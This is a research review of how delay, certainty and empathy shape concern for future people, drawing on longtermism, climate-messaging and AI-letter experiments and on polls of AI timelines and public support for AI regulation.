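People may care little about future generations because they think nobody can help them, or they may tell themselves that nothing can be done because they don't care. Law et al. tested both possibilities, using the Longtermism Beliefs Scale as one measure of concern. Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a moral priority now. Respondents rate their agreement, from 0 to 100, with 28 statements about protecting humans who will live between 1,000 and a million years from now, and their ratings are averaged.

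To change participants' certainty, the researchers told them of a supposed general consensus among experts that efforts today had at best a 10%, 50% or 90% certainty of reducing future risks. With 960 participants, the effects on concern were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,803 people, without the 50% version.

This time the effect was clear. Compared with the 10% group, the 90% group was about 33 points more certain that action today could help. It also scored about seven points higher on the Longtermism Beliefs Scale and about seven points higher, again out of 100, on support for legal reform to protect future generations, and it felt more moral obligation to future people.

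Doubt seems to reduce concern, but by less than a simple correlation would suggest. Among people who read the same statement, a 33-point difference in certainty went with a difference of about 17 points on the scale. More than half of that association must come from something else, such as general optimism or an existing interest in the future. The statement may also have changed more than certainty, because readers who learn that experts are confident may infer that those experts consider the work worthwhile.

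The last study, with 1,098 participants, tested the reverse explanation, that people invent doubts to excuse a lack of concern. One group imagined clearing broken glass from a hiking trail to protect others, then reflected on the idea that people's welfare matters equally whenever they live. The exercise raised scores on the scale from 61.3 to 65.4 but left certainty almost unchanged, at 62.7 compared with 61.8 in the control group. Law et al. say that this rules out the reverse explanation.

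That conclusion is too strong. The exercise raised concern by only four points. Even if the correlation between concern and certainty came entirely from concern affecting certainty, that increase would have raised certainty by about two points. The smallest true effect that a study of this size would usually find was about five points. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that certainty affects concern, but little evidence on whether concern also affects certainty.

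### When a distant harm is also a doubtful one

For AI, this means a later date can reduce support even among people who do not discount the future. A respondent who reads that AI will arrive in 2060 may doubt the forecast, or expect someone to solve the problem before then. She may also doubt that a law passed in 2026 will still have any effect by then.

Doubt about whether the disaster will happen is easy to confuse with doubt about whether precaution would prevent it. Law et al. varied only the second. A nearer date could strengthen one doubt and weaken the other, so an experiment on AI timelines would have to measure both.

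Stating the odds does not remove the problem, because people don't fully accept them. In the study with three groups, participants who read that experts were at best 10% certain rated their own certainty at 39% on average, and those who read 90% rated theirs at 72%. Participants who had to compare a 50% chance of saving a present life with a 50% chance of saving a future one may likewise have believed the future chance was lower than stated.

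### How far ahead people think concern should extend

When asked about principles instead of trade-offs, people say that concern should extend far into the future. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, reports five preregistered studies with 3,876 Americans. The title refers to a principle associated with the Haudenosaunee Confederacy of indigenous North American nations, that decisions should consider people seven generations ahead. The researchers asked how many future generations people should consider when making collective decisions, and defined a generation as everyone born within 25 years.

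Most participants belonged to a group whose concern faded with distance, and they gave an average of about nine generations, or 225 years. A smaller group, whose concern for future people was high and did not fade, gave an average of about 19 generations. When asked about government legislation, the two groups gave averages of about eight and 14 generations. A catastrophe in 2060 would come within the first two generations, so it is very close by this standard.

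These averages probably exaggerate how far ahead a typical person looks. The answers varied so widely that a few very large numbers must have pulled the averages up. The question also began with the statement that most people share an obligation to protect the world for future generations, which made it awkward to give a low number. Agreeing that a generation should count also doesn't show how much it should count. In two further studies, Law and colleagues measured how much obligation or concern people felt towards successive generations. These feelings fell almost to zero after about fifty generations, or 1,250 years.

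### Weaker empathy for future suffering

People's feelings for others may weaken with distance in time more than their moral principles do. Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, asked Americans to imagine Mary breaking her ankle while jogging, either in 2022, the year it was then, or in 2047. People felt less distress about the later accident, although they expected it to hurt about as much. The same pattern appeared when Mary had trouble breathing. Both differences in distress were small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

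In the breathing experiment, people who imagined Mary suffering 25 years in the future felt less distress than those who imagined her suffering now, but they agreed more strongly that future lives should count as much as present ones. They were also more willing to treat 300 people in 50 years instead of three people today, though participants as a whole leaned towards treating the three. Imagining one particular future person may have made future people in general seem more real.

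Coleman and DeSteno also removed most of the empathy gap in another experiment by having some participants spend 30 seconds picturing the face and sounds of a person suffering 200 years from now. These participants then felt about as much empathy for that person as others felt for someone in the present. The researchers warn that harm from advanced technology may be harder to picture because people have no past experience to draw on. This problem is much greater for an AI disaster in 2060 than for a broken ankle in 2047.

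### When choices cost money

Hypothetical choices cost participants nothing, so Coleman and DeSteno also gave 2,448 people the chance to donate part of $20 to a real charity that reduces air pollution. Half read that the charity would help people alive today, and half that it would help people living 200 years from now. The first group gave an average of $10.50 and the second $9.89.

People who donated to help future generations gave only about 6% less than those who donated to help people today, even though neither they nor their grandchildren will ever meet the recipients. The researchers attribute the difference to weaker empathy, but they measured empathy after the donation, so people may have adjusted the feelings they reported to match what they gave. The stakes were also low, because the researchers carried out only five participants' decisions.

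In a climate game by Jacquet and others (2013), players paid their own money towards a shared target that stood for preventing dangerous climate change, and holding back money could lose the group its reward. Players cooperated less when the reward came weeks later instead of the next day, and least when it went into planting trees, which would mainly benefit later generations. Delay can therefore weaken cooperation even when players know the rules and the payoffs. But the game does not isolate concern for later people, because the tree-planting option changed both when the benefits came and who received them.

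Hauser and others (2014) found more willingness to protect the future, provided that everyone had to follow the same rule. Successive groups drew money from a common pool, which refilled for the next group only if the current one took no more than half. When players decided individually, a minority usually took so much that the pool ran out after the first group. When the players' median vote set what everyone could take, the pool usually survived. Most players were willing to leave something for strangers who could never repay them. Voting let them limit what the minority took and assured them that others would not take advantage of their restraint.

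The voting game resembles regulation more than a donation does, because a law also binds people who would not hold back voluntarily. A person might give nothing to an AI safety charity and still vote for a rule that applies to every company. But as Law and colleagues point out, the "generations" in games of this kind are successive rounds of play, not real generations. The players also knew exactly how much restraint would save the pool, whereas nobody knows how much regulation would prevent an AI catastrophe.

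### Less care, more doubt, or both

People seem to care somewhat less about future people and also to doubt that they can help them. Evidence of doubt includes the reasons Cropper's respondents gave and an experiment in which concern changed when certainty did. The best evidence that people care less is that participants felt less empathy for a future victim, even though they expected that victim to feel about as much pain as a present one. It is unclear how much each factor contributes, because no study has measured both in the same choice while checking which odds people believed.

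The claim that people barely care about future generations is much less secure. It rests mainly on questions in which people choose between fewer lives now and more lives later. The apparent indifference weakens or disappears when people divide a fixed number of lives between generations. The donation experiment also weakens the claim, since it found a gap of only a few per cent.

Almost all the recent participants were Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They may be younger and more used to abstract puzzles than the voters campaigners need to persuade. Cropper's participants were closer to the general public, but they answered in telephone interviews of about 12 to 15 minutes more than thirty years ago.

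A bigger obstacle to applying this work to AI is the length of the delays studied. Most of the recent experiments concern people who will live a century or more from now, whereas the choice between 2030 and 2060 mostly affects people who are already alive. How people discount the lives of unborn strangers is therefore a poor guide to how a parent would weigh the two dates. Only the surveys from 1990 and 1991 covered delays of five, ten and 25 years in any detail.

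## Climate experiments on nearness and on children

Climate researchers have been testing for more than fifteen years whether people do more about a danger when it seems near. Many of their experiments use dates that people alive today can expect to see. Several measure support for particular policies, but none measured support for AI regulation.

### Making climate harm seem nearer

Campaigners were advised to bring climate change "closer to home" before there was much evidence for the advice. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, knew of only three experiments that varied distance alone. One compared regional with national climate trends, and another flooding in the participants' own British city with flooding in continental Europe. The nearer version did not increase support for dealing with climate change in either experiment.

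In the remaining experiment, people saw a poster about a local danger such as forest fires, a poster about rising seas worldwide, or no poster. The local poster made people more willing to act than no poster did, while the global poster made no clear difference. Brügger and colleagues point out that nobody compared the two posters directly, so the experiment doesn't establish that the local one worked better. One effect can be statistically significant and the other narrowly miss significance even when the posters work almost equally well.

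*A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) collected 84 studies, including 51 experiments. Several experiments found that distance made no difference to policy support, two found more support when the harm or the policy was near, and two found more when it was distant.

Some of this conflict probably comes from the methods. "The distant future" meant ten years away in one experiment and the end of the century in another. Many researchers never checked whether their text had changed how distant climate change felt, and some who did check found that it hadn't.

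Bashir and others (2014) changed how near a year felt without changing the date, since a new date would also have given readers new information about the danger. They showed Canadian students a timeline that ended either soon or many decades later. On the longer line, the gap between the present and a given year takes up less space, so the year seems closer. Students for whom the year felt closer were more inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways. But the samples were small (65 and 182 students), and the experiments did not measure support for laws.

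A later review, *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023), is more sceptical and concludes that reducing distance does not reliably increase climate action. The psychologist Ben Newell summarises its evidence in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). In 27 opinion polls from around the world, most people already saw climate change as happening now and nearby. As early as 1997, almost half of Americans thought it had begun. Many people therefore learn nothing new from a message that climate change is near, and the 30 experimental studies in the review gave very little evidence that such messages increase action.

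### Changing the date

Two research teams varied when climate harm would occur, so their studies are the closest climate counterpart to an experiment on AI timelines. *Here and now, there and then* (2016), by Laura Rickard, Janet Yang and Jonathon Schuldt, used "departure dates", after which a place's climate will be unlike anything in its recorded past. Participants in New York State and Singapore read about life in New York City or Singapore after a departure date of 2020, 2047 or 2066.

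The effects depended on participants' politics and country. According to the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*, American conservatives supported climate policy most after reading about New York in 2066, which combined the nearest place with the latest date. Before the study, Rickard suspected that 2020 might be close enough to cause despair.

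The study is too small for campaigners to conclude that late dates work better with conservatives. Keller and colleagues report 193 American participants, all students, divided among six combinations of city and date plus a control group. Each group therefore had about 28 people, only some of them conservative.

*Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (Fesenfeld and Rinscheid, 2021) had a much larger sample of 9,911 voters in Germany and the United States. Changing how the text presented the timing of climate change did not increase support for policies or feelings of dread. People who already considered climate change urgent were more likely to support policies that would place little burden on them, but not policies that would visibly change their behaviour, such as measures against eating meat or driving petrol cars. Someone who saw only the correlation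 for the less burdensome policies might have wrongly expected an urgent message to increase support.

Brügger and colleagues offer several reasons why nearness might fail. In line with construal level theory, nearness may draw attention to the costs and inconvenience of acting as well as to the harm. People also differ in which places they care about. Someone with strong ties to a town may respond to a threat there, while someone who has moved every few years may care more about the planet as a whole.

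Nearness may also change what people base their views on without changing the average view. In two experiments reported in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016), participants who focused on nearby effects relied more on fear when judging climate risks and deciding what to support, while those who focused on distant effects relied more on their scepticism. A message about nearby effects could therefore increase support among people who fear climate change but have little effect on those who don't.

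### Separating time from place, likelihood and victims

Most descriptions of near and distant climate risks differ in several ways at once. If a researcher moves a flood from Bangladesh to the reader's own county, the victims change along with the place, and the flood may seem less likely. Wang, Tan and Tsai (2025), in *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences*, separated these differences with a conjoint experiment. Researchers using this design describe a scenario by several features and set each one at random, so they can estimate each feature's effect.

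They recruited 700 Republicans, a group that tends to resist climate policy, and asked each of them to imagine five floods.

| Feature | Versions | Effect on climate attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One year or one decade from now | Mostly none detected |
| Place | Own county or a county in a far-away state | Mostly none detected, though a local flood raised support for flood protection |
| Likelihood | Extremely likely or slightly likely | Mostly none detected |
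| Victims | An area with many Republican voters or many Democratic voters | 2 to 5 percentage points higher for Republican areas |
| Severity | About 100 deaths, or a few injuries and no deaths | 3 to 10 points higher for the deadlier flood |

The dates of the floods made little difference, even though each participant read five scenarios and could easily notice that one flood was a year away and another a decade away. But that nine-year gap is much smaller than the one between 2030 and 2060. Participants also paid little attention to likelihood, which should matter a great deal to anyone weighing expected harm, so they may have treated the floods as stories rather than forecasts. The study is still a working paper, and it does not report its estimates for time precisely enough to show how large an effect they rule out.

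The result for victims may also reflect coolness towards Democrats as much as concern for fellow Republicans, because it compares the two groups. In a measure of salience, participants ranked climate change against the economy, education and social security, and placed it only slightly higher when the victims were Republicans. The evidence for that shift was weaker than for the effect on policy support.

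Severity mattered in this experiment but not in a Spanish one. In *The limits of alarm*, Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia (2026) showed each of 3,019 people one of six projections for 2100, with warming of between 1.5°C and 4°C. The worst projection included a tripling of extreme weather events. Neither support for state-funded climate measures nor willingness to pay higher taxes for them changed significantly. In a second survey of 3,997 people, the researchers held warming at 2.5°C and varied the disasters they named, such as floods or heatwaves, and again found no consistent effect.

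The studies' different designs may explain their different results. The American participants compared five floods with stated death tolls, while each Spanish participant saw a single graph, with no milder or worse version to compare it with. Voters, like the Spanish participants, usually hear one warning at a time. Rodon and colleagues also suspect that 2100 was too remote to influence people, but their experiments did not include an earlier date.

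### Do voters dislike delay, or doubt the promise?

Experiments that change the date of a harm don't show how people react when a policy's benefits are delayed. Jacobs and Matthews (2012) studied this in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, a non-climate experiment that varied when a policy's benefits would arrive and tested several explanations for any loss of support.

Jacobs and Matthews found that support fell when benefits came later, mainly because participants were less sure that a policy would work as promised over a long period and that later politicians would stick to it. They found little evidence that people were simply impatient. Doubt that action could help also reduced people's concern in choices about future lives.

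Delay also seems to matter for climate and other environmental policies. Keller and colleagues describe a conjoint experiment by Sparkman and others (2021) in which 3,587 Japanese residents supported policies less when the benefits were later or more distant. The experiment does not show whether they preferred earlier benefits because they were impatient or because they doubted that later ones would arrive.

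The distinction matters for AI because the two explanations suggest different remedies. If voters are impatient, a law against a danger in 2060 will be unpopular however well it is designed. If they doubt that the law will last, a regulator with secure funding or a treaty that is hard to leave might win their support, even though the danger is just as far away. The same doubts could lead voters to reject a policy against a danger in 2030 if they think companies will find a way around it.

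### Legacy and letters to the future

Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) studied the legacy motive, the wish to be remembered well by future generations or to leave them something good. In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, they asked some participants to write about what they wanted future generations to remember them for. These participants then gave more to an environmental charity than a control group did, and expressed stronger belief in climate change and stronger intentions to help the environment.

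Writing to someone in the future may work in a similar way. Shrum (2021) had 1,879 Americans write a letter to a future generation, an essay on the effects of climate change, or something unrelated. Keller and colleagues report that the letter made 2050 feel closer than the other two tasks did. An appeal to future people can therefore make them feel closer in time as well as socially, so its effect can't be attributed only to who bears the risk.

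Vlasceanu and others (2024) ran the largest test of such methods, comparing 11 brief interventions with a control condition among 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants wrote a letter to a child they were close to, describing what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. The child would read it as an adult. Another intervention aimed to make climate change feel closer by describing recent disasters in the participant's own country. The table shows the most effective intervention for each outcome.

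| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policy | Letter to a future generation | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information online | Text designed to provoke negative emotions | +12.1% |
| Effort on a tedious task that paid for tree planting | None | No increase, and several interventions reduced it |

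The interventions mostly affected people who already accepted that climate change was real. No single intervention was best for every outcome. The largest improvement was in sharing a post, which takes a few seconds. Even the letter, the most effective intervention for policy support, would shift an evenly divided electorate only slightly.

### Letters from one's own child

If writing to a child helps a little, receiving a letter from one's own child might help more, and AI can now produce such letters cheaply. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. All the parents received two pictures of 2050, one in which society had taken little action on climate change and one in which it had acted decisively.

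The control group read both as a factual policy report. A second group read letters from an unnamed person living in 2050. Parents in the third group gave their child's name, age, gender and location and chose an avatar. GPT-4 used these details to write letters in the voice of that child as an adult. The researchers measured support for a package of climate policies on a seven-point scale. They also gave each parent a $0.50 bonus to keep or donate to a tree-planting charity.

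The next table compares each kind of letter with the factual report. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Letter from an unnamed person | Letter from own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 | +0.63 points (0.47 to 0.79) | +0.54 points (0.37 to 0.71) |
| Support for the policy package | −0.01 points (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 points (−0.25 to 0.14) |
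| Share of parents who donated | +3 percentage points (−2 to 9) | +4 percentage points (−2 to 10) |
| Perceived likelihood of the good future | −0.42 points (−0.62 to −0.21) | −0.30 points (−0.51 to −0.09) |

Both letters made parents feel more for people in 2050, but neither detectably changed their support for the package or their donations. Support for the eight individual policies, including coal taxes and renewable energy subsidies, did not clearly change either. The child's letter worked no better than the stranger's on either main outcome.

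Among parents, each extra point of empathy was associated with about half a point more support for climate policy. If empathy had caused all of that difference, the letters should have raised support by roughly 0.3 points, which is well outside the confidence intervals. Either empathy has a smaller effect than the correlation implies, or the letters also reduced support in some other way.

Powdthavee and colleagues found one possible explanation when they looked further into the data. Parents who read letters rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, and people who thought it less likely tended to support the policies less. But this association is too weak to cancel out an increase of 0.3 points. For the stranger's letter, it would account for a drop of only about 0.1. More likely, raising someone's empathy for a few minutes does not give them the other beliefs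 and values that highly empathetic people tend to have.

The letters also did not change fear or motivation to act, the two feelings most closely linked to policy support. They did not clearly change whether parents thought climate change would mostly affect strangers, or how uncertain parents were about its effects. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether extra empathy produces support, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a danger feels closer.

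Uneven losses from the groups weaken the comparison. As planned in advance, the researchers analysed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both scenarios, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. That left 659 parents in the control group, 515 in the group assigned the stranger's letters and 480 in the group assigned the child's. If the groups began at equal size, about 82% of the control group remained but only 59% of the group assigned the child's letters. Parents who persisted with the letters may have been unusually interested in the subject, which would tend to make the letters look more effective than they were. Even so, the letters showed no effect on support.

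### Why the letter experiments disagree

The large international test found that letters increased policy support, while the experiment with American parents did not, but the two results conflict less than they appear to. The international test's increase of 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 corresponds to about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. That is inside the parent experiment's confidence interval for the stranger's letter and just outside its interval for the child's letter.

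The American experiment was also too small to detect such an effect reliably. Its confidence intervals imply that the smallest true effect it would usually detect is about 0.27 points, and around eight percentage points for donations. The international test had roughly 5,000 people per group and could detect much smaller changes. Powdthavee and colleagues therefore give good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one.

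The tasks also demanded different amounts of effort. Participants in the successful experiments wrote something, which required them to think of a particular child or of their own reputation, and perhaps to commit themselves on paper. The American parents read a text they knew a machine had written. Fornwagner and Hauser (2022) found that parents invested more in climate action when their own child was watching than when a stranger's child was. A real child in the room is a much stronger influence than an imaginary letter, and the parents may also have been trying to look good.

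The comparison groups also differed. The international test compared its letter with a text unrelated to climate, so the result includes any effect of simply thinking about the subject. Powdthavee and colleagues compared their letters with a factual report that described the same two futures, so their experiment tests whether a personal letter increases support more than plain information does. If the report itself had increased support, the letters would have had to increase it further to show an effect.

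Finally, the studies found effects on different outcomes. Zaval and colleagues found an increase in donations, and the international test found an increase in policy support but not in effortful action. Combining these outcomes into one measure of "engagement" would hide the differences. In *Connecting on climate*, Miniard found that people who felt similar to a climate victim donated more often than people who did not (46.6% against 34.0%), but the experiment had not assigned that feeling at random, and generous people may find it easier to see themselves in others.

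### What transfers from climate to AI

The climate findings most likely to apply to AI are those that do not depend on the weather, energy or party politics. One is that a message can increase empathy without increasing support for a policy. A film about a child growing up under dangerous AI could easily move parents without changing their view of a licensing law, because they would still have to believe that the law would work and was worth its cost. The doubts that Jacobs and Matthews found should also apply to AI, since they concern governments in general. A message tested on almost 60,000 people raised climate policy support by less than three per cent, so campaigners would need evidence before expecting a single AI message to do much more.

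The weak results for dates are harder to apply to AI because climate opinion in the United States is much more partisan than opinion on AI. Wang and colleagues note that an American's views on climate change can reliably indicate which party they support. Someone who has used a subject to express party loyalty for twenty years has reasons to ignore new information about it, so a message about AI may have more effect. But partisanship cannot explain all the disappointing results, since the warnings also had no effect in Spain, where climate change is not especially politicised.

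Partisanship also limits how far the more encouraging findings apply to AI. Republicans may respond to Republican flood victims because climate change already divides the parties. That gives no reason to expect a similar effect for an AI catastrophe that would kill people of every party, although job losses concentrated in particular regions might produce one.

A second difference is that people can see climate harm. Telling people that this harm is near adds little when most already believe it has begun. Far fewer people can have a settled view about when transformative AI will arrive, so a date may be new information to them. But they have never seen an AI catastrophe, and a forecast of one may seem too speculative to take seriously.

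Living through climate harm seems to influence climate opinions more than reading about it. *Disaster experience mitigates the partisan divide on climate change* (2024) reports that personal experience of extreme weather in Texas narrowed the partisan gap on climate beliefs and policies, while scientific information linking the weather to climate change did not. *Experience and Self-Interest* (2026), using survey data from 148,712 people in 137 countries, finds that climate shocks increased support for cutting emissions only among people in places vulnerable to climate change. Lasting exposure may also matter, since Reny, Reeves and Christenson found in *Rising seas, rising concerns* that long-term vulnerability to rising seas was associated with people's opinions and behaviour on global warming.

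If public opinion about AI works the same way, it may respond more to serious incidents than to forecasts. But people would have to connect the incident with the larger danger. Brügger and colleagues found that the link between extreme weather and concern was most consistent among people who blamed climate change for the weather. Someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may blame the criminal or the bank, and see no connection with superintelligence.

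The third difference is that most climate harm is gradual. If New York's departure date is 2066 instead of 2047, the city still gets hotter before and after it, and the case for cutting emissions is much the same. The arrival of transformative AI might be a deadline after which laws can no longer help, and if it came thirty years later, many older people would not live to face the danger. People therefore learn more from a date for AI than from one for climate change, so the absence of an effect in climate experiments is weak evidence that AI dates will have none.

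Climate and AI precautions also place different burdens on the public. Climate policy can change what people eat, drive and pay for heating, whereas a rule on testing AI systems falls first on the companies that build them. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid found that people who felt more urgency about climate change were more likely to support undemanding climate policies, but not demanding ones. If the same is true of AI, urgency should be more closely linked to support for mandatory testing than for a long pause that would keep better products or medical treatments from the public.

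## When people expect advanced AI, and whether they then want more regulation

A message that AI is near can only change the views of people who thought it was far away. Their number is hard to estimate. Half of Americans say they expect AI to match human experts within two years, but most Swedes, answering a different question, say AI will never do every job as well as people. It is even harder to tell whether people who expect AI soon also want stricter rules, because pollsters usually report the two answers separately.

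### How soon people expect it

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, ran its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021 and 2023. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a one-time supplement that asked 1,099 American adults, a sample balanced to match the census, about AI risk and how soon three kinds of AI would exist. According to the Sentience Institute, the median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

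Pauketat and colleagues left the three terms undefined to learn how people interpreted them. Many specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, but respondents' median estimate for AGI was three years earlier than for human-level AI. Some may have taken "general" to describe a chatbot that can discuss anything. The medians exclude everyone who answered that the technology would never arrive.

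A Swedish survey shows how much that omission can matter. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 people to take part in 2024, and 1,026 did. Respondents first said whether AI would lead to a given development. Only those who said yes then chose a period, from less than one year to more than 20. The medians below are calculated from the published distribution of answers.

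| Development | Share who expect it | Median among those who expect it | Median if "never" counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 6–10 years | 6–10 years |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 41% | 6–10 years | Never |
| AI that does all jobs as well as people | 28% | 11–15 years | Never |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 34% | 11–15 years | Never |

The typical Swede expected that AI would never match people at every job, though a reader who saw only the third column would think Swedes expected it to do so by the late 2030s.

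The wording of the questions probably added to the scepticism. The Swedish question was about jobs, and Fors Connolly and colleagues point to a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. The superintelligence question also combined two predictions, so anyone who expected superintelligence to stay under control had to answer no.

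Americans gave much earlier dates in a poll that defined its terms. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, in which 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years and 49% expected "superhuman" AI within five. Very few answered "never", which was one of eight options, whereas the Swedish respondents had to decide first whether to answer "never".

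The definitions may also have influenced the dates. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report of the same poll, respondents read that several companies were working on expert-level AI and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within weeks or months. Few respondents expected such a fast transition, so they did not simply repeat what they had read.

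The public gave a much later date when asked a narrower question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median was 2030 for AI experts, 2028 for superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 2037 for the public. The public's answer is hard to reconcile with the 2025 poll, whose definition of expert-level AI included writing critical software and running a company's strategy for years. The difference in samples could explain this, but a more likely reason is that a concrete task makes people think about what could go wrong.

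The public sample also expected AI to be able to complete tasks about three hours long by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already complete longer ones.

Researchers can also ask for a probability instead of a date. In an earlier American survey, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the public gave a 54% chance that machines would outdo the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years. Someone who gives that answer has neither a short timeline nor a long one, and asking for a single year would hide that uncertainty.

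### Extinction within ten years or fifty

People may expect powerful AI soon and still think that any disaster is remote. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports an online survey of 2,444 Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities in April 2023, with results adjusted to represent the adult population. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, while 22% thought so for the next fifty. So more than half of those who thought extinction at least moderately likely within fifty years did not think so for the next ten.

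Shortly before, the polling company YouGov had asked about extinction from AI without a time limit, and 44% called it at least somewhat likely. The answer options also differed, so the missing time limit does not explain the whole gap.

Elsey and Moss estimate that 72% of adults would say they worry little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Most people doubted that extinction would happen even within fifty years, and 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse. Asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

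Worry was more closely associated with expecting general harm from AI than with expecting extinction. Elsey and Moss suggest that losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction, and that people dwell on it because they can do something to prepare. Another explanation they offer is that a question about overall harm covers every kind of concern.

The result is partly due to the question being about daily life. In YouGov's poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, but "concerned" can mean that an outcome seems likely, that it would be terrible, or that it keeps someone awake. Elsey and Moss measured something closer to the last. They had no figures for how much people worried about other issues, so 72% may be less unusual than it sounds.

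### How much regulation people want now

Recent polls find that large majorities support regulation in general, but far fewer people support stopping development. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

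In an October AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). Later that month, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

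Support for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows this with a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. The ban would have lasted until research proved such systems safe.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% support, 12% oppose |
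| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% to 66% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if slower | 86% support, 9% oppose |

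Voters preferred the ban by 46 points when the alternative was no regulation, but rejected it by 45 points when the alternative was mandatory standards. A poll that asks only whether people support a ban will therefore count as supporters many who would prefer something milder. Both the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute advocate AI safety policies, and the June survey used volunteers from online panels. But Quinnipiac, which does not advocate such policies, found even more support for standards.

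Some of this agreement is shallow. In the AIMS supplement, 71% of those with an opinion agreed with a statement supporting regulation that slows AI, and 37% agreed with a statement opposing such regulation, so some people apparently agreed with both.

### Do shorter timelines go with more support?

The Sentience Institute argues that if people expect AGI or superintelligence within five years, policy-makers should expect more public support for AI legislation. It supports this common assumption by citing the short median timelines, but does not check whether the individuals who gave early dates were the ones who wanted laws.

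Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the AIMS supplement to predict support for slowing AI, through public campaigns or regulation, and support for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI (AI that can have experiences such as pain). Their predictors were demographics, exposure to AI, trust in government, AI companies and AI itself, and perceived risk. They did not include timelines as a predictor, although the same people had answered the timeline questions.

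Demographics and exposure together explained 6% to 8% of the differences in people's support. Adding trust raised the figure to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. With the other factors held constant, people one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher on support for bans. People who trusted government more tended to support both policies more, while those who trusted AI more tended to support them less.

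The perceived-risk index averages agreement that AI is likely to cause extinction and that it may harm the respondent, Americans and future generations. None of these four statements includes a date, so the index does not measure when people expect advanced AI.

The AIMS data are public, so anyone can add the timelines. With 1,099 respondents, an analyst would usually detect a correlation as weak as about 0.09, which would account for less than 1% of the differences in support. Two choices would matter a good deal:

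- People who answered "never" need a category of their own. Leaving them out would remove the very people who should care least about AGI if the assumption is right.
- The analyst should look at the result before adding perceived risk. If an early date makes AI seem more dangerous, and the danger makes people want regulation, holding perceived risk constant would hide the effect of the date.

Even a clear correlation could reflect reverse causation, especially because AIMS respondents answered questions about AI risk and safety before giving their forecasts. Agreeing that AI might cause extinction and that governments should ban the most powerful systems may have led some respondents to expect those systems sooner than they otherwise would have.

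Attention to AI news could also influence both when people expect advanced AI and whether they want more regulation. Bullock and colleagues measured how often people used AI or came across news and stories about it. People with more exposure were less supportive of slowing AI, but this association disappeared once the analysis controlled for trust, which suggests that they were less supportive mainly because they trusted AI and its makers more. If heavy users also expect AGI sooner, then expecting it early might go with opposition to regulation, rather than the support campaigners expect.

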